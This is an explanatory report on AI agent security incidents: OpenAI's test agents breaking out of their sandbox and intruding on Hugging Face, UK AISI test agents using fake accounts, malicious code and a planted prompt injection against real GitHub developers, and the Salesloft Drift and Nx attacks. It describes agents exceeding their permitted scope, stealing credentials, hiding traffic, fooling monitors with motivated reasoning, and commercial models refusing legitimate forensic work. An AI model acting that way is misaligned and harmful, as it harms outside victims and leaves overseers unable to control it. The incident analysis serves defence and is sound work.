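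## How the Hugging Face intrusion was detected and stopped

Hugging Face ended the break-in on 13 July 2026 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI was running them but did not realise they were involved until 20 July, and it needed Hugging Face's help to find out. OpenAI's staff had come across the agents' improvised message board more than once before the attack, so a lack of warnings does not explain the delay.

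The timeline below combines OpenAI's technical report with Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (published 27 July 2026). Times are in UTC.

| Date | At OpenAI | At Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using the message board and forbidden internet access | |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator rights over the package store | |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to an ExploitGym run, which they leave running | |
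| 4–5 July | The store crashes and staff discover the break-in | |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | |
| 8 July, 00:06 | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt store | |
| 9 July, 02:28 | | First action in Hugging Face's reconstruction |
| 11 July, 04:38 | | First leak of internal data |
| 13 July, 14:14 | | Last recorded action |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 16 or 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face whether the attack affected OpenAI's data | |
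| 19 July, 12:03 | An alert points to unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the tests | |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the attack | Hugging Face has already replaced two of the stolen credentials |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the research models | |

### Warnings before the attack

Agents had been writing files to the package store unnoticed for between two and a half and five weeks when the team saw the message board in late May. OpenAI's account of the events describes a file from 8 May, but its table of key dates lists one from 20 April as the first known case.

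On 27 June, the staff on call were alerted to a scan of the internal network for open entry points. They did not realise how serious the situation was. The evening before, agents had gained administrator rights over the store and created two administrator accounts for themselves. The responders saw that an ExploitGym run was using the store both as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network, but they let the run continue. From 29 June, agents could run their own commands on the store's server.

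Stopping that one run might not have prevented the July attack, since many other runs used the same store. Inspecting the store more closely would have been more likely to prevent it, because the two new accounts could already be found there.

Staff responded much faster to the crash. They opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July, found an unauthorised account, took the store offline and had a rebuilt one in service less than five and a half hours later. They also removed the credential that many runs had shared, and reported the flaw to JFrog, which develops the store's software. But they had repaired only the weaknesses they knew about, and the agents in the next round of tests had the same reasons to look for others. Less than two days after the rebuilt store came online, an agent used it to load a public web page.

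Sabin (2026) writes in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. The June alert is the hardest to excuse because staff had already worked out that the run was doing something it was not supposed to do.

### How Hugging Face noticed the intruder

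Hugging Face and OpenAI give different time spans for the attack. Hugging Face's reconstruction covers four and a half days, including the time the agents spent setting up a base on an outside server. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's production systems to 11–13 July. About 58 hours passed between the first leak of internal data and the last recorded action.

Most of the attack happened over a weekend. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the Italian technology firm noze, lists 1,135 recorded actions on Friday, 10 July, when the agents were mostly exploring, and 7,677 on Saturday, when they got inside.

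Several of Hugging Face's security tools picked up parts of the attack. According to SANS, a security training institute, the early probes were each too weak a signal to trigger escalation. Hugging Face uses a language model to sort through its security data, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that correlating these signals exposed the break-in.

Later accounts are more critical. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that the system connected the signals but rated their severity too low to alert the staff on call. noze's summary of the same timeline places the failure earlier, stating that the signals were never connected during the attack. ZenML's version fits better with Hugging Face's disclosure. In both versions, Hugging Face's systems contained the evidence before anyone there acted on it.

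Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, 16 July, that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week, so its staff probably recognised it on Monday the 13th. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes, any day of the week. This suggests the weekend contributed to the delay.

Once people were involved, they found that the agents had come in through a component that processes datasets uploaded by users. Hugging Face could respond without knowing who the attacker was. It shut down the component and cut off internal network access, then replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected groups of servers and worked with the hosting company to close the agents' outside base. As a precaution, it also replaced credentials for systems the agents did not seem to have entered and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

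A stealthier attacker might have stayed in the systems longer. SANS points out that nobody had told the model to be stealthy, so its activity was conspicuous and repetitive. The agents did hide some of their activity, though, by encrypting much of the data they moved.

### What the agents had taken

By 13 July, the agents had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and had administrator access to at least one group of servers. They had downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud accounts, databases and staff messaging system. They had also copied a private 731 MB file belonging to CyberGym, a set of hacking tests related to ExploitGym.

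Hugging Face found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets that seemed to contain ExploitGym or CyberGym challenges and solutions. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) quotes this finding from the company's summary, which also reports that the agents read some records of search queries. Five is a small number for such a deep intrusion, probably because the agents were looking for something specific.

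They also seem to have avoided destroying anything. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, observed that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it used a setting that only simulates the result. His biggest takeaway was that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026).

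The accounts differ on how close the agents came to altering Hugging Face's software. OpenAI reports that on 13 July an agent modified a private code repository, proposed a change and triggered an automatic process that ran a small piece of the agent's code. According to ZenML's summary, Hugging Face's rules blocked such attempts. noze reports that a review found no unauthorised changes to the code. All three agree that nothing reached the released software.

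The copying was irreversible, but Hugging Face learned who had done it, which victims of data theft often don't. OpenAI can delete the copies on its own machines, but the agents had also stored material on public websites, where other people could have found it. In one case, they encrypted a private archive, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face.

### Reading 17,600 actions

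To replace the right credentials, Hugging Face had to know which ones the agents had seen. While stopping the attack, it had recovered some of the agents' logs from their outside base. It matched these with records from its own systems and reconstructed about 17,600 actions, in roughly 6,280 groups. The first disclosure, on 16 July, reported more than 17,000 actions.

Most of these actions had achieved nothing, and the logs contained a lot of misleading material. SANS describes long passages of text that the agents had written to themselves, and test code that looked like tools for hiding an intruder. Hugging Face therefore used AI agents to read all the logs, work out the order of events and separate real damage from misleading entries.

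Hugging Face first tried commercial models that run on their developers' servers, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. They refused much of the work because Hugging Face had to submit real attack commands and harmful code for analysis, and the models' safeguards could not tell an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai whose weights anyone can download. It ran the model on its own machines, so it also did not have to send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

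According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only about a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken. GLM-5.2 helped to find the rest by working out how the agents had encrypted them. If Hugging Face had relied on the simple search, it could have left many stolen credentials in use, except those it replaced as a precaution.

Hugging Face estimates that AI did in hours what would normally have taken days, while SANS estimates that the work took about a day instead of three or four. The delay caused by the refusals is harder to estimate. They probably slowed the investigation more than they slowed the shutdown, which did not depend on reading every action.

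Hugging Face does not treat the refusals as an argument against safeguards on commercial models. A model that helped everyone who claimed to be investigating an attack would also help attackers. The company recommends that defenders choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it. After the attack, OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders access to its models for security work.

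### How OpenAI learned of its part

After Hugging Face disclosed the attack, OpenAI contacted the company as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's report dates this to 17 July, while Willison, working from the company's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates it to 16 July. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible. Hugging Face had written that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

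OpenAI's next lead came on 19 July, when a monitoring tool reported unusual requests connected with the package store's access rights. Agents in new test runs were breaking into OpenAI's own systems. Some of them ran on a different research model and had found a signing key that earlier agents had left in the store. They used the key to make themselves administrators again. The earlier compromise was still affecting OpenAI's systems after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

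While investigating the alert, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved in an account on another company's service. On 20 July, it asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. Hugging Face answered that it had already replaced two of them in response to a break-in to its own systems. Willison says all the credentials had been cancelled, but OpenAI's report mentions only two. The two companies now suspected that they were investigating the same incident.

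Hugging Face then mentioned that its investigation had turned up two more matches, the network name of OpenAI's package store and the outside account where OpenAI had found the credentials. If Hugging Face already had these clues when OpenAI first contacted it, the two companies could have found the connection about three days earlier by comparing evidence. But OpenAI had asked only as a customer, so Hugging Face had no particular reason to share what it had.

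Hugging Face itself detected and stopped the attack on its systems, as OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement, on 21 July. The statement also said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the anomalous activity internally, which is true of the break-in on OpenAI's own systems but gives the company too much credit for discovering the attack on Hugging Face. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because it did not warn the researchers running the test. OpenAI's chronology supports this, since it lists no alert between the 7 July restart and 19 July.

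### Where the time went

OpenAI lost time at different points in June and July. In June, the alert came about a day after agents gained administrator rights. Eight days after the alert, staff realized that someone had taken over the store, and they took it offline that day.

The July alert came far too late, eight days and seven hours after the first leak at Hugging Face and almost six days after the last recorded action there. It came eleven and a half days after the agents first accessed the internet on 8 July. OpenAI then took at most another day and a half to link its agents to the intrusion at Hugging Face.

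OpenAI staff began stopping the tests 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert, before they knew of that connection. At that point they knew only that agents were misbehaving inside the company. Stopping the agents before fully explaining their behavior is right in a case like this, because investigators can read the logs afterward.

Within three hours of the alert, agents had read 956 secrets from a service where OpenAI stores keys and passwords, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had triggered the alert. Agents then took control of an underlying server and created another administrator account. Three minutes before staff began stopping the runs, one agent solved its assigned challenge in the intended way.

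At Hugging Face, the corresponding times are less clear. The 58 hours include a period when its automatic system had signals of the attack but had not alerted anyone. Staff seem to have closed the way in quickly once they found it.

An earlier alarm would have helped OpenAI in July but made little difference in June, when the alarm worked and staff decided to let the run continue. Hugging Face needed its existing alarm to reach a person.

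### What OpenAI's response still achieved

OpenAI's halt came after the July attack on Hugging Face had ended, but it stopped the agents from going further into OpenAI's own systems. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, shut down six programs that agents had started on the company's servers and disabled 311 sections of the store that served as message boards. They also began rebuilding the affected systems.

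Later that day, they blocked ExploitGym completely and cut the test environment off from the package store. If they had stopped only the runs that triggered the alert, agents in later tests could have found the same messages and keys.

Shutting down the models took longer. By 23 July, OpenAI reported that it had stopped all work with the family of research models involved and locked away their weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. It then found another version from the same family still in occasional use and shut it down on 29 July, ten days after the alert.

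The investigation also found victims who might not have known that agents had used their accounts. As part of the attack on Hugging Face, agents had entered four accounts on four other services, using credentials exposed online. They relayed traffic through one account, stored data in another, and only read the contents of the other two. OpenAI also found a few accounts that agents had entered during other tests. It said it would notify the services' owners directly so that they could close the accounts or replace the credentials.

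One of the four cases shows how hard it can be to decide whom to warn. The agents operated from an application that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to the public. Modal's platform was not at fault, and Hugging Face revised its report to make this clear. The customer had to secure the application, but only Modal or an investigator was likely to know that it had been used in an attack.

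The agents had found several previously unknown flaws in software that other companies also use. OpenAI reported the flaws to JFrog, which could then fix them, and this may have protected many more organisations. An attacker who found the same flaws would have had good reason to keep them secret.

### Whether OpenAI's usual safeguards would have helped

OpenAI argues that the safeguards in its commercial products, which it had switched off or left out for the test, would have detected the agents' conduct as unsafe. The evidence is stronger for some of these safeguards than for others.

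The first is a set of classifiers, programs that recognise dangerous hacking requests and block them. OpenAI found that they would have flagged the models' output in ExploitGym, which is unsurprising because the test consists of hacking tasks. They would probably also have flagged an agent that was honestly attempting its assigned task, so using them would have made the test impossible without showing which agents had gone out of bounds.

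In Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model has standing instructions to stay within its limits and avoid harmful actions. OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with these instructions and the software that surrounds the model in Codex. In preliminary experiments, the models' tendency to break into systems outside the task could fall to less than 1 percent of its earlier level.

Even so, a large test can contain enough agents for a rare behaviour to matter. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the same reduction had applied to them, up to seven would still have taken part:

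**700 × 1% = 7**

This is only an illustration, because seven agents might never have found each other, and most of the 700 joined an attack that others had already started. But a single agent found the exposed Hugging Face credentials and was the first to steal data. The experiments do not show whether a much smaller group would have got as far.

The last safeguard is a second model that reviews an agent's riskier actions before they happen and either blocks them or asks the user. OpenAI ran it on transcripts from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each one. This is encouraging because the model reviews what an agent does, not only the subject of its task. But OpenAI ran it after the incident, when the company already understood the attack. An unattended test also has no user to ask, so the model would have to block the action itself or alert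 someone who could.

All these results come from OpenAI, and Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to examine its safeguards. The company's claim is plausible for customers who use its products with every protection in place. It applies less to research tests, where OpenAI will sometimes have to run models without some protections to find out what the models can do.

A flag also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the run after the alert of 27 June. OpenAI also claims that its present system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. If the breach is dated from the first leak at Hugging Face, the alert would have come before 04:38 on 10 July, which was about five hours before an agent found the exposed credentials. That would have left time to prevent the theft, but only if whoever received the alert had stopped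 the test. OpenAI has since told its staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes.

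## The UK AI Security Institute's test agents on the open internet

Twelve days after Hugging Face shut out OpenAI's agents, AI agents in a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) began attacking people outside the test. AISI is a government body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes how its agents spent several days trying to deceive software developers. AISI had given the agents internet access, so unlike OpenAI's agents, they did not have to break out of a sandbox.

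The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for hacking exercises. Each agent had to solve a challenge, such as finding a protected piece of data. The institute let the agents use the internet because a human attacker could use it and because the agents needed to download tools. It also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full ability.

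The institute ran the challenge 122 times with seven models. The table combines its figures with one from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which states that Anthropic's model Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
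| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five. Most of the 19 actions belonged to one long attack by a single agent.

After failing to solve its challenge by permitted means, that agent tried a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will install. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* explains that the agent had come across a developer on GitHub, a site where programmers publish and review code. The developer's email address used a domain that also appeared in network records inside the test. The agent wrongly concluded from this that infecting the developer's project would give it control of its target. It proposed a malicious change to the project and used false identities to press for approval.

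The institute reports that no agent tried to break out of the sandbox or attack the institute's own systems. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic examined eight other Mythos 5 runs and found that in six of them the agent repeatedly tried to guess the evaluation computer's password. These statements could both be true if the institute does not count the computer it gave the agent to work on as one of its own systems.

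### Three days to notice and an hour to stop

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team running the test began reading the agent's records within minutes and found the proposed change on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert, the team had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. At OpenAI, more than five hours had passed between the July alert and the first attempt to stop the tests.

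But the agents had been out of bounds since Saturday 25 July. Even if the first such action came late that evening, more than two days passed before anyone noticed, compared with about an hour for the response.

The halt may not have ended the worst attack. According to XenoSpectrum, that agent kept going until it reached its token limit, the maximum amount of text its run allowed. If so, the halt only stopped other active runs and prevented new ones from starting.

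The alert came from general traffic monitoring, which the institute had not designed for tracking evaluations. The agents were free to use the internet, so a connection to GitHub would not have looked suspicious. Tor stood out because, as Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out, an agent with legitimate internet access had no obvious need to hide its traffic. This agent used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. If its ordinary connection had been enough, the institute might have taken much longer to find out.

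Several people could see parts of the attack before the institute did. The argument over the malicious code was public on GitHub, but its readers did not know that an AI agent was writing, or who was running it. The institute could have established both from the agent's records, but nobody was reading them at the time.

Three days is short compared with some of Anthropic's cases. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) covers four tests in which a configuration error connected Anthropic's models to the internet and they gained access to outside systems. A search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of these cases but missed the fourth, from January 2026, which Anthropic discovered only in August while assembling records for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The UK institute is also auditing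 its past evaluations, since the agents in those tests could have done something that nobody noticed.

### What remained after the shutdown

Some effects of an agent's actions end when its machine is taken offline. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the GPT-5.6 Sol agent used public tunnelling services to make hacking tools on its test machine reachable from the internet. Once the institute isolated that machine, outsiders could presumably no longer reach the tools.

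The Mythos 5 agents had acted mostly on other people's systems. A proposed code change stays on GitHub until someone accepts, rejects or removes it, so a maintainer can accept it long after the agent that wrote it has stopped running. One agent had also hidden instructions for the developer's AI coding assistant in a GitHub post, a prompt injection that could take effect whenever the assistant next read the post.

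The agent also sent messages to developers, some with malicious files. The institute could warn the recipients, but it could not take back messages they had already read or be sure of deleting every copy of the files. The false accounts remained too, and anyone with the passwords could keep using them.

In a separate run, according to iTnews, a Mythos 5 agent published the login details of its own GitHub account so that other agents on the same test could use it, and later added written instructions for working together. UK AISI confirms that later agents found and used what it had left. As with the message board in OpenAI's package store, ending a run did not erase what its agent had left for others. But OpenAI owned the package store and could take it offline itself, while the institute needed GitHub's help.

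The institute says it contained the incident within about an hour of discovery. That is accurate for the agents' own activity, but cleaning up what they left behind took longer. By the time the institute published its report, a week after the alert, it had worked with GitHub to remove this material and notify the users the agent had contacted. It had also contacted other affected parties. The exposure may therefore have lasted up to ten days, although the institute gives no date for the end of the clean-up.

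### The people who stopped the code

The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, and credits this largely to people outside the institute. A project maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in an isolated environment.

SC Media, citing Reuters, identified that member of the public as Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old student at the University of Texas at Dallas. Demir warned the maintainer that the proposed change would install malware. The agent altered the code to look harmless and argued with Demir in the public discussion, where a second false account posted in support of the first.

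Demir did not realise that the other two participants were the work of an AI agent and began to doubt the warning. Demir resolved this doubt by running the code in isolation and evaluating it with help from Anthropic's Claude. Demir also found the hidden instructions for the developer's coding assistant. The maintainer then closed the proposal for security reasons.

Other barriers helped a little. GitHub suspended an account that an agent had used to publish malicious projects, and the agent appealed the suspension. Risky Bulletin reports that some of Mythos 5's safeguards prevented more extensive hacking.

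The institute concedes that several cases were near misses whose outcome depended on human vigilance. Demir had no duty to check the code and could easily have given up when two apparent users disagreed, whereas persuasion would not have worked against a technical barrier.

### Why the agents went beyond the task

No one told the agents to deceive anybody. The institute attributes the deception to the agents' persistence on a hard task and to its own settings, which gave them the means and opportunity to deceive.

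Some agents on the more difficult range mistakenly received the instructions for the easier one, which put the network they needed for the intended solution off limits. An agent that believed these instructions would conclude that it could not succeed without breaking the rules. OpenAI's agents had also gone furthest out of bounds when their tasks looked impossible. But the apparent impossibility of the task can't be the whole explanation, because some of the institute's agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve it properly.

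The institute also had not told the agents what they were not allowed to do on the internet. It had assumed that models with alignment training, which teaches them to respect limits and avoid harm, did not need such instructions. Clearer rules would probably help, but there are signs that they would not be enough. XenoSpectrum reports that in 7 of 10 Mythos 5 runs with the faulty instructions, the agent tried to attack the route those instructions had ruled out.

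Internet access and disabled classifiers had been common in such tests, and the institute admits that it did not reconsider the risk quickly enough as models improved. The incident is limited evidence about ordinary use because customers could not buy the models with these settings. The institute also saw no clear sign of similar activity outside tests.

### Whether the agent knew its targets were real

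In August the institute could not say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The agent's written reasoning was inconsistent. At one stage the agent concluded that GitHub was probably real, but it still treated the developers as characters in the exercise.

The institute investigated this further in simulations that started just before the agent submitted its malicious change (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, software periodically replaces the older part of an agent's record with a summary. The researchers added up to 16 pieces of information to that summary which suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. They then either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

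After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when questioned, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it continued the task instead of answering questions, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. Adding a further section that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 samples out of 25, though an operator would normally put such a prohibition in the original instructions and not in a summary.

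Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human programmer who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finishing tasks causes it, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training to test this.

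This kind of reasoning could also delay detection, because a monitor that reads an agent's explanation may accept it. Anthropic found that its own after-the-fact monitor would probably have missed a similar Mythos 5 incident for this reason. Some agents offer no explanation to check. In the simulated attacks, models considered the possibility of real harm in only 11 to 57 percent of runs, depending on the model.

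The evidence comes largely from the models' own reasoning and answers, and nobody can fully verify that these reflect what drove the models' behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge this weakness.

### Newer models and the outside review

To test whether the attack was a one-off, the researchers also ran eight models on 100 simulated hacking challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60 percent of runs, and OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra did so in 32 percent. The other six models ranged from 0 to 8 percent. When Mythos 5 did not try, its main stated reason was a practical obstacle, such as being unable to create an account, so it might have attacked more often if the obstacles had been easier to overcome.

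The result for GPT-6 Astra is hard to interpret because in 89 percent of runs it correctly stated that its tools' responses were fabricated, and it might behave differently on the real internet. But Mythos 5 had also called its targets simulated during the July incident, when they were real people, so an operator can't dismiss an attack just because the agent called it a simulation.

Anthropic's later models did much better, and Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. The institute is less sure, because the newer models more often recognised that they were taking an alignment test. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2 percent of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave worse on an ordinary task.

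The institute paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. By 1 October it had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and it was resuming most of its evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

It had also promised an independent review by METR, two of whose staff had helped investigate the OpenAI incident. The institute was still sharing transcripts with METR when it published its own investigation on 23 October, and METR does not appear to have released any findings since. The detailed public analyses so far come from the institute, which ran the test, and from Anthropic, which made the model.

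## Stolen access through Salesloft Drift and the Nx packages in August 2025

The agents that broke into Hugging Face and attacked developers on GitHub were being tested with some of their usual safeguards switched off. A year earlier, outsiders attacked two tools that companies were using for ordinary work. In one case, attackers stole an AI chat agent's access tokens and copied business records from its customers. In the other, malicious software prompted AI coding agents on developers' machines to look for sensitive files. Both attacks became public on 26 August 2025.

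### How thieves got Drift's tokens

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. It belongs to Salesloft, which sells software for sales teams. Many companies had connected Drift to Salesforce, the service where they keep records of their customers, sales and support requests.

To set up such a connection, a company gives Drift an OAuth token, a credential that lets one program use an account on another service without the password. Access tokens usually expire after a while, so Drift also held refresh tokens, which let a program get new access tokens without new approval from the company. This is convenient for an agent that has to answer visitors at any hour, but it also keeps the access open when the agent is idle.

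The thieves had access to Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025, according to a company statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*. They downloaded code, added a guest user and explored the systems behind Salesloft and Drift. They then entered Drift's account with the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for its customers' connections. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into the GitHub account.

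The best account of what the thieves did next is *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Google's threat intelligence group. It dates the first exports to 8 August and the last known ones to 18 August. The thieves first counted the records in categories such as accounts, users and support cases, and then exported large amounts of data. Afterwards they searched their copies for passwords and keys to other services, including AWS and the data storage company Snowflake. Google thinks these credentials were their main aim.

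The thieves took the Drift chat agent's tokens and sent their own requests to Salesforce, without deceiving the agent or influencing its reasoning. Drift was not a confused deputy, because it did nothing on the thieves' behalf. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped, and the model had no chance to refuse because it never received a request from them.

### Why the exports looked normal

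The attack did not require a flaw in Salesforce's core platform, as SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) points out. CyberInsider explains that the thieves used valid credentials to run structured queries, the normal way for a connected program to get data out of Salesforce. The companies had approved Drift's access, so the queries would have passed a check on whether Drift was allowed to read the records.

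No single party was well placed to notice the theft. Salesforce received the queries, but they came with an authorised program's credentials. Salesloft ran Drift, but the thieves used the tokens from their own machines, so the queries probably did not pass through Salesloft's systems. Customers had logs of activity in their Salesforce accounts, although few would have had a reason to read the entries for a chat agent they had used for months.

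Many requests came through Tor, which also gave away the UK AI Security Institute's agent a year later. Some came from a program that identified itself as "Salesforce-Multi-Org-Fetcher", a strange name for a chat agent. A customer could have noticed these unusual details by comparing Drift's requests with its usual traffic, but not by checking Drift's permissions.

The thieves deleted the query jobs they had run, but the logs remained. Google therefore advised customers to check their logs for unusual activity by the Drift user and to ask Salesforce for the exact queries. This helps a company work out what the thieves took, but only after the theft.

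### What the revocation stopped

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the active access and refresh tokens that connected Drift to Salesforce. Salesforce also removed Drift from its app store. The revocation prevented further use of those tokens, but it came twelve days after the first known export and two days after the last, so the thieves may already have finished.

It also left Drift's other connections open. On 26 August, Google repeated Salesloft's view that customers who had not connected Drift to Salesforce were unaffected. Two days later, Google corrected this and advised every Drift customer to treat all tokens stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised. It had found that the thieves also took tokens for Drift Email and used them on 9 August to get into a very small number of Google Workspace email accounts. Google revoked those tokens too. If it did so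 on the day it confirmed the theft, the tokens had remained usable for 19 days after their first known use.

The email tokens had narrower permissions, which limited the damage. They worked only for accounts that someone had connected to Drift, so the thieves could not use them to read the rest of a company's email.

Salesloft publicly disclosed the theft on 26 August, according to Elastic, a software company that used Drift. This was 18 days after the first export and six days after the revocation. By then, Google, Salesforce and Salesloft had notified the organisations they knew to be affected, but Google's notice does not give the dates of these messages. A customer that first heard on 26 August had lost at least eight days in which it could have replaced passwords and keys in the stolen records.

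Some customers also had to find out for themselves whether they were affected. Elastic received no notification, but it investigated and found that its Salesforce records were unaffected and that the thieves could have reached one email account through Drift Email.

Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. This is probably the best available figure, but it may include organisations that were not affected, and Google's own notice gives no total. The victims included security companies such as Cloudflare and Zscaler, according to Cyber Daily's *Salesloft Drift hack dates back to a March compromise* (2025). A company could protect its own network well and still lose data, because the weak point was at a supplier whose systems it could not inspect.

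Salesloft later announced that the incident was contained and that it had restored the connection to Salesforce. Help Net Security's *Salesloft Drift data breach* reports that the company based this on an investigation by Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, which also confirmed that the Salesloft and Drift systems were separate. The claim covers Salesloft's own systems, but an AWS key that the thieves found in a customer's support records keeps working until the customer replaces it.

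### How an outsider's title took over the Nx project

Nx is a free set of tools for building software, installed about six million times a week. Its maintainers publish it as packages on npm, a public registry where developers download JavaScript code. On 26 August 2025, attackers used a stolen publishing token to upload malicious versions to npm.

The attackers got the token by exploiting a confused deputy. GitHub lets a project run automatic jobs, called workflows. On 21 August, the Nx team added one that checked whether the titles of proposed changes followed its format. Strumpflohner explains in *S1ngularity*, the maintainers' post-mortem, that the workflow would execute any commands hidden in a title. Anyone can propose a change to an open project and choose the change's title, and the workflow ran with the project's permissions rather than the proposer's.

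The attackers then needed only four steps:

1. They proposed a change whose title contained hidden commands.
2. The title check executed the commands and gave them a temporary GitHub token with the right to change the project's files.
3. They used this token to start a second workflow, which normally published new versions of Nx, with their own script in place of the real one.
4. The second workflow had access to the npm publishing token, and the script sent this token to the attackers.

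The workflow had permission for each step it took, and GitHub could check this. But the check did not cover who had supplied the instructions, so an outsider with no rights over the project was able to use the workflow's authority. Prompt injection works in a similar way, except that the attacker's text misleads a language model instead of a conventional program.

Someone pointed out the flaw on the social network X before the theft, six hours after the Nx team added the workflow. The team saw the post the next afternoon and removed the workflow within half an hour. It also turned on a security scanner for its code, which found nothing critical. The team did not see how anyone could use the title check to steal passwords or tokens, because the check itself had no access to any.

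However, the workflow was still in older branches (separate versions of the project), and the attackers used one of these branches on 24 August. GitHub's audit logs recorded their actions, but the team did not connect the entries with the theft until 27 August. If someone had noticed the entries immediately, the team would have had about two days to cancel the publishing token before the attackers used it.

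### Four hours on npm

The maintainers' security advisory, which GCVE's *mal-2025-41439* (2025) reproduces, gives the times almost to the minute. The first malicious versions appeared at 6:32 pm US Eastern time. A user reported the problem on the project's GitHub page at 8:30 pm, but no one on the team noticed until 9:58 pm. At 10:44 pm, npm removed most of the malicious versions and blocked further ones. Using the sum for exposure time, with the user's report as the first alert, this gives

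**118 + 88 + 46 = 252 minutes**

or a little over four hours. The longest part was the time before anyone raised the alarm, but the 88 minutes in which the report sat unread were the easiest to avoid. The attackers published two more versions only seven minutes after the report.

The main Nx package was removed from npm after four hours, but the advisory shows that two related packages stayed up until 6:20 the next morning, almost twelve hours after they first appeared. Strumpflohner writes that the packages were completely removed after four hours, which is wrong for those two.

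Developers had little reason to distrust the new versions, which had the right name, came from the official registry and carried a higher version number, as any update would. The malicious versions lacked the signature showing where the real Nx packages were built. The maintainers could tell from this that the packages had not come from their own publishing system, but npm still let people install unsigned packages.

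Some victims never chose to install Nx. Nx Console, an extension for a popular code editor, downloaded the latest version of Nx just to check its version number, so someone who only opened the editor that evening could have run the malicious code. The advisory adds that AI agents and other programs can install packages without the user intending it.

### What the AI coding agents did

Once installed, the malicious package ran a script that collected passwords and tokens from the developer's machine. The script also looked for AI coding agents (Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Amazon's Q) and prompted any it found to search for files that might be sensitive. It ran them in modes that skip the usual requests for the user's approval. It then uploaded what it had collected to a new public repository on the developer's GitHub account.

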